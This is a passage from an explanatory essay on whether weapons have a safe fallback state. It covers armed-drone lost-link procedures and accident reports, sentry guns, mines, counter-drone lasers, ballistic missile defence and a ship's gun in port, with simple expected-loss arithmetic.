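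| Linked missile in flight | If it can reach empty ground | On a long flight | Yes, once it is down | Seldom necessary | Conditional | A short flight or a jammed link (none) |
| Fire-and-forget missile in flight | It cannot cease | No | No | Does not help | None | A command link and a longer flight (conditional) |
| Shell in flight | It cannot cease | No | No | Does not help | None | Guidance and a command link (conditional) |
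| Mine | Mostly, once it deactivates | Not for someone who meets it earlier | Yes | By troops watching the gap | Conditional | No timer or back-up (none) |
| Ship point defence under attack | No | Yes | For seconds | Partly, by decoys and other weapons | None | Very good decoys, or no likely attacker (real) |
| Ballistic missile defence under attack | No | Yes | For minutes | Partly, by other layers and shelters | None | A predicted impact on empty ground (real) |
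| Counter-drone system | Depends on what the drone is for | Yes | Against a drone with only a camera | By guns, jammers or shelters | Conditional | Several attack drones at once (none) |

### What a drone does when its link fails

Among weapons, an armed drone that has not released its missile has the closest equivalent to a car's minimal risk condition. Its crew may be on another continent, so its designers had to decide what it would do if it lost contact with them. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to American air traffic controllers, defines "lost link" as loss of the command link between the control station and the aircraft. The term covers both the uplink, which carries the crew's commands, and the downlink, which reports the aircraft's condition.

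When some drones lose their control link, they switch their transponders to code 7400, which alerts air traffic controllers, and begin a flight that the crew programmed earlier. The FAA says this procedure should include at least a route, altitudes, points to circle, communications procedures and places to end the flight if the drone can't be recovered.

The drone can therefore circle, return, land or crash on purpose. Circling only gives the crew time to restore the link. Landing and crashing both leave the drone stopped, but crashing is acceptable only where nobody is underneath.

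The U.S. Air Force calls the Reaper drone's fallback the emergency mission. Under the drone's manual, *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), pilots update the emergency route for weather, threats, terrain and restricted airspace, and crews check its status at least once an hour. When flying low, they stay at least one nautical mile (1.9 kilometres) from high ground and leave extra room when manoeuvring in case the drone loses its link and turns. On the way home, they delete each waypoint as they pass it, until the whole emergency route lies within direct radio range of the crew at the base, typically about 130 kilometres. Without these updates, a drone that lost its link could fly back the way it came or into a mountain.

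The master arm switch and the trigger must both be off until the crew intends to release the missile. A drone that loses its link in ordinary flight should therefore return with its missile unreleased, and a ground crew makes the weapons safe before the drone taxis back.

### How the drone's fallback fails

The fault that cuts a drone's command link can also make its fallback fail. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes the loss of a Predator, an older armed drone, on 7 January 2016. Its flight computer malfunctioned and reset itself, and the drone lost its command link. It then followed an emergency mission that the fault had probably corrupted, flew towards the wrong waypoint and altitude, and descended into the ground. The crew muted the command link, as the lost-link checklist required. This should have started the planned route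 home, but the drone no longer had a sound plan to follow.

A Predator crashed in a similar way on 21 August 2017. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found no evidence that the aircraft had attempted its emergency mission. The investigators blamed its primary control module, which maintenance staff had replaced six days earlier. In both crashes, the link and the fallback depended on one module, so a single fault could disable both.

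A crew can also be wrong about whether the fallback has begun. In another Predator crash, in March 2016, the crew thought they had lost both links and that the drone was flying its emergency mission. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the drone had regained the command link but not the return link. It was receiving commands from a control position whose throttle was at idle, and it descended until it hit the ground.

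A fallback that is sensible in one phase of flight can be risky in another. In August 2023 a Reaper lost its uplink as it touched down, and it automatically took off again to go round for another landing. Four seconds after the link returned, the drone stalled, and the pilot made the stall worse by pulling up steeply. U.S. Air Force investigators blamed the lost link and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure, but the fallback had put the drone back in the air when it was seconds from stopping on a runway.

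In September 2009 an armed Reaper over Afghanistan stopped responding and headed for the border with Tajikistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). A crewed F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile at it. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said commanders ordered the shot only after exhausting every way of regaining control. The drone hit a mountainside in a remote area, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says there were no reports of civilian injuries. The fighter could serve as a flight-termination system only because it was close enough and the land below was nearly empty.

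Some drones that lose their link are never found. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* presumes that a Predator carrying one Hellfire missile crashed in Afghanistan in July 2011 after its return link failed. After another drone lost its link in September 2017, radar controllers could not locate it with certainty near its emergency route, and Air Force investigators finished their work without finding the wreckage. A missile that was never launched should still have an unarmed fuze, but anyone who finds it could take the explosive.

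A drone that loses its link and lands normally doesn't get an accident report, so these reports can't show how often the fallback works. The January 2016 and August 2017 crashes each cost a little over $5 million and injured nobody. The drone still has a real fallback despite these failures, because a car can also fail to reach the shoulder. The fallback would be inadequate if troops under fire needed the drone's missile, as in the earlier example of the platoon under rocket attack.

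### Sentry guns and what they protect

A sentry gun is a fixed gun that uses cameras and other sensors to watch a border or a base. South Korea developed two well-known types, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis 2. According to StrategyPage (2020), the Super aEgis 2 can detect people up to 3 kilometres away and can operate automatically. It is unclear whether it has ever shot anyone in that mode. The gun has many safety features to prevent accidental firing, but the maker can modify most of them at a customer's request, so two guns of the same model may have different fallback states.

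Suppose the gun covers an unoccupied strip of land and its recogniser cannot classify a figure 3 kilometres away as a soldier or a refugee. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, the person needs 33 minutes to reach the gun, so it can hold fire while a patrol goes to look. If the patrol is late, the person crosses an unoccupied line, and soldiers can search for them afterwards.

If a hut with sleeping soldiers stands behind the gun and the figure appears 100 metres away, running at 5 metres a second, the soldiers have 20 seconds, as the ship's crew had in the opening example. On the same invented scale, an intruder who crosses the empty line does a harm of 5, and an attacker who reaches the hut does a harm of 100. If one figure in ten is an attacker, the expected loss from holding fire is 0.5 on the empty line and 10 at the hut. The gun and the evidence are the same in both cases, but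 holding fire meets the earlier limit of 5 only on the empty line.

The demilitarised zone between the Koreas has features of both cases, since it is mostly empty but has troops behind it. The SGR-A1 reportedly treats anyone who enters as an enemy. That is a poor assumption if, as StrategyPage reports, most such border incidents involve North Koreans trying to escape and gain asylum. A gun that held fire and called a guard would be much better for them.

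Requiring the gun to hold fire whenever its link fails could weaken deterrence. Velez-Green, then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, used the Korean border to argue that autonomous weapons can sometimes make conflict less likely. If the gun deters an attack partly because it will fire, the requirement gives an attacker a reason to cut the link first. Soldiers who can quickly take over the watch would remove much of that advantage, so they are an important part of the fallback.

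### Munitions in flight and mines

Most of these weapons have a real fallback state until someone releases them, because a missile, for example, can stay on its rail. After release, whether a weapon has a fallback depends largely on whether anyone can still steer it. Loitering munitions and missiles with a data link therefore have a conditional fallback, while fire-and-forget missiles and shells have none.

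Mines can reach a stable condition without anyone's help, but they may take weeks to do so. On its third day, a mine with a 30-day timer is as dangerous as one without a timer. The fallback protects people who live nearby only if fences, warnings or guards keep them away until the timer runs out. A commander who cannot arrange those precautions should treat the mine as having no fallback until then.

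### Lasers and microwaves against drones

A laser weapon heats one spot on a drone, such as a wing or a camera, until it fails. The operator or software tracks the drone to keep the beam on that spot. A 20-kilowatt laser emits 100 kilojoules in five seconds. If half of that heated the target, it could melt about 50 grams of aluminium, which may be enough to ruin a control surface. A microwave weapon emits pulses that disrupt or burn out a drone's electronics, and its wider beam can affect several drones at once.

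Both have an advantage over a gun because switching off the beam leaves no munition in flight. Light covers 2 kilometres in about 7 microseconds, so the beam on a wrongly targeted aircraft ends almost as soon as the operator switches it off. If the operator notices the mistake in the first second, the laser may not yet have burned through anything. But even a brief exposure can injure a pilot's eyes, and a beam that misses its target keeps going. Even with the much weaker targeting laser on a Reaper, crews must switch it to safe if the link falters during a simulated attack, because the laser might change from its training mode to the real one.

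The incoming drone keeps flying when the laser is off. At 50 metres a second, it covers the 2 kilometres in 40 seconds. A laser can engage only one target at a time, so if each takes two seconds to aim at and five to heat, the operator can destroy five before a sixth arrives. Keeping the laser off for ten seconds to check one doubtful track would let at least one more through.

Such weapons are moving out of testing. In October 2025 the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush used a 20-kilowatt laser on its flight deck to shoot down drones at sea, according to Military Times' *Why aircraft carriers are the best (and worst) place for laser weapons* (2026). An executive at AV, which makes the laser, said there were 17 drones. If all 17 had come at once, a crew spending seven seconds on each drone would have had to start when the drones were about 6 kilometres away.

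The carrier's nuclear reactors could easily recharge the laser. Destroyers have less spare power because their radars use so much, although AV's executive thought this should not be a significant obstacle on the newest ones. If the laser ran short of power during an attack, the ship would be in the same position as if its crew had switched the laser off, and would need a gun or missiles to defend itself.

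In March 2026, during waves of Iranian drone attacks, the Pentagon was pushing to field lasers within 36 months (Keller 2026, *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years*). In September the Army awarded AeroVironment (AV) a $468.8 million contract for the Locust X3 (SlashGear, *The U.S. Army Just Acquired Its First High-Energy Laser System*). The laser produces 20 to 35 kilowatts or more, can disable drones of up to about 600 kilograms, and uses AI to detect, track and prioritise them. It could be ready by early 2028 (Bernstein 2026, *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons*).

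Whether a laser weapon has a fallback state depends at least as much on where it is used as on the type of laser. The Space Force plans to use lasers against drones at its Cape Canaveral launch site (Altman, 2026, *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport*). If staff there are unsure what a drone is, they may be able to keep the laser off and delay a launch. A drone that is only filming would then do little harm, but one carrying explosives could still hit a fuelled rocket, so a delay would be a much better fallback before fuelling than after it.

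Defenders can also force many commercial drones into a fallback by jamming them, because these drones respond to a lost link by hovering, landing or flying home. Jamming works badly against a drone that receives its commands through a fibre-optic cable or finds its target without commands.

### Ballistic missile defence

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, much like a thrown stone. If it flies its maximum range *R*, its flight lasts roughly

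*t* = √(2*R*/*g*),

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and the formula ignores air resistance and the curve of the earth. That gives about 4 minutes for 300 kilometres and 7.5 minutes for 1,000. Defenders have less time than this, because they must detect the missile and their interceptor must reach it. Holding fire takes no time, but it only lasts until the missile lands.

Once a ballistic missile's motor has burned out, a computer can estimate where it will fall, which gives the defending crew information that a ship's crew facing a cruise missile lacks. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends mainly against shorter-range rockets, uses such estimates to ignore those heading for open ground. Holding fire is a fallback in these cases, and it also saves an interceptor. But if the estimate is uncertain by 2 kilometres and a town is 1 kilometre from the predicted point, the crew cannot safely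 hold fire. The estimate is even less reliable if the warhead can manoeuvre late in its flight.

Firing in doubt is also less dangerous at high altitude than at sea. A missile with a range of 300 kilometres can climb to about 75 kilometres, where there are no airliners. With *W* at 1 and the earlier values of *k* = 0.7 and *H* = 100, the threshold for firing is only about 0.014. The main loss from a mistake may be the interceptor. SlashGear gives the price as $3.7 million for a Patriot missile and $15.5 million for a THAAD missile, which intercepts at higher altitudes. A battery that uses its interceptors on false tracks may have none left for a real attack.

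Patriot works at lower altitudes, where *W* can be much larger. In 2003, Patriot interceptors fired at a false ballistic missile track killed the pilot of a real aircraft. So even when the computer labels a track as a ballistic missile, a crew can't assume that firing would be harmless if the track is false.

People on the ground can reduce *H* by taking shelter, and four minutes is often enough if the warning works. A second layer of interceptors may stop what the first misses. Neither is likely to bring the risk to an accepted level if the warhead is nuclear and heading for a city.

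### The same gun at sea and in port

A Phalanx gun on a ship under attack normally has no fallback state. In the earlier example, once an attack was likely, both holding fire and firing far exceeded the limit of 5.

When the same ship is moored in a friendly port, its gun passes all four tests without any change to its hardware or software. The chance that a fast object overhead is a missile might be 1 in 10,000, so holding fire has an expected loss of 0.01. Stray rounds could land in the town, and if that raises *W* from 30 to 200, the threshold for firing rises from 0.30 to 0.74. The crew can leave the gun off for weeks while harbour patrols and shore defences keep watch.

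A port is not always safe, however. In October 2000 suicide bombers brought a small boat alongside the destroyer USS Cole in the harbour at Aden and killed 17 of its crew. On the scale used here, with *H* still at 100, holding fire no longer meets the limit once the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 20, wherever the ship is. Commanders therefore need to reconsider whether holding fire is safe whenever the threat changes, and a certificate that the gun "has a safe state" would be misleading if it did not specify the conditions under which that is true.
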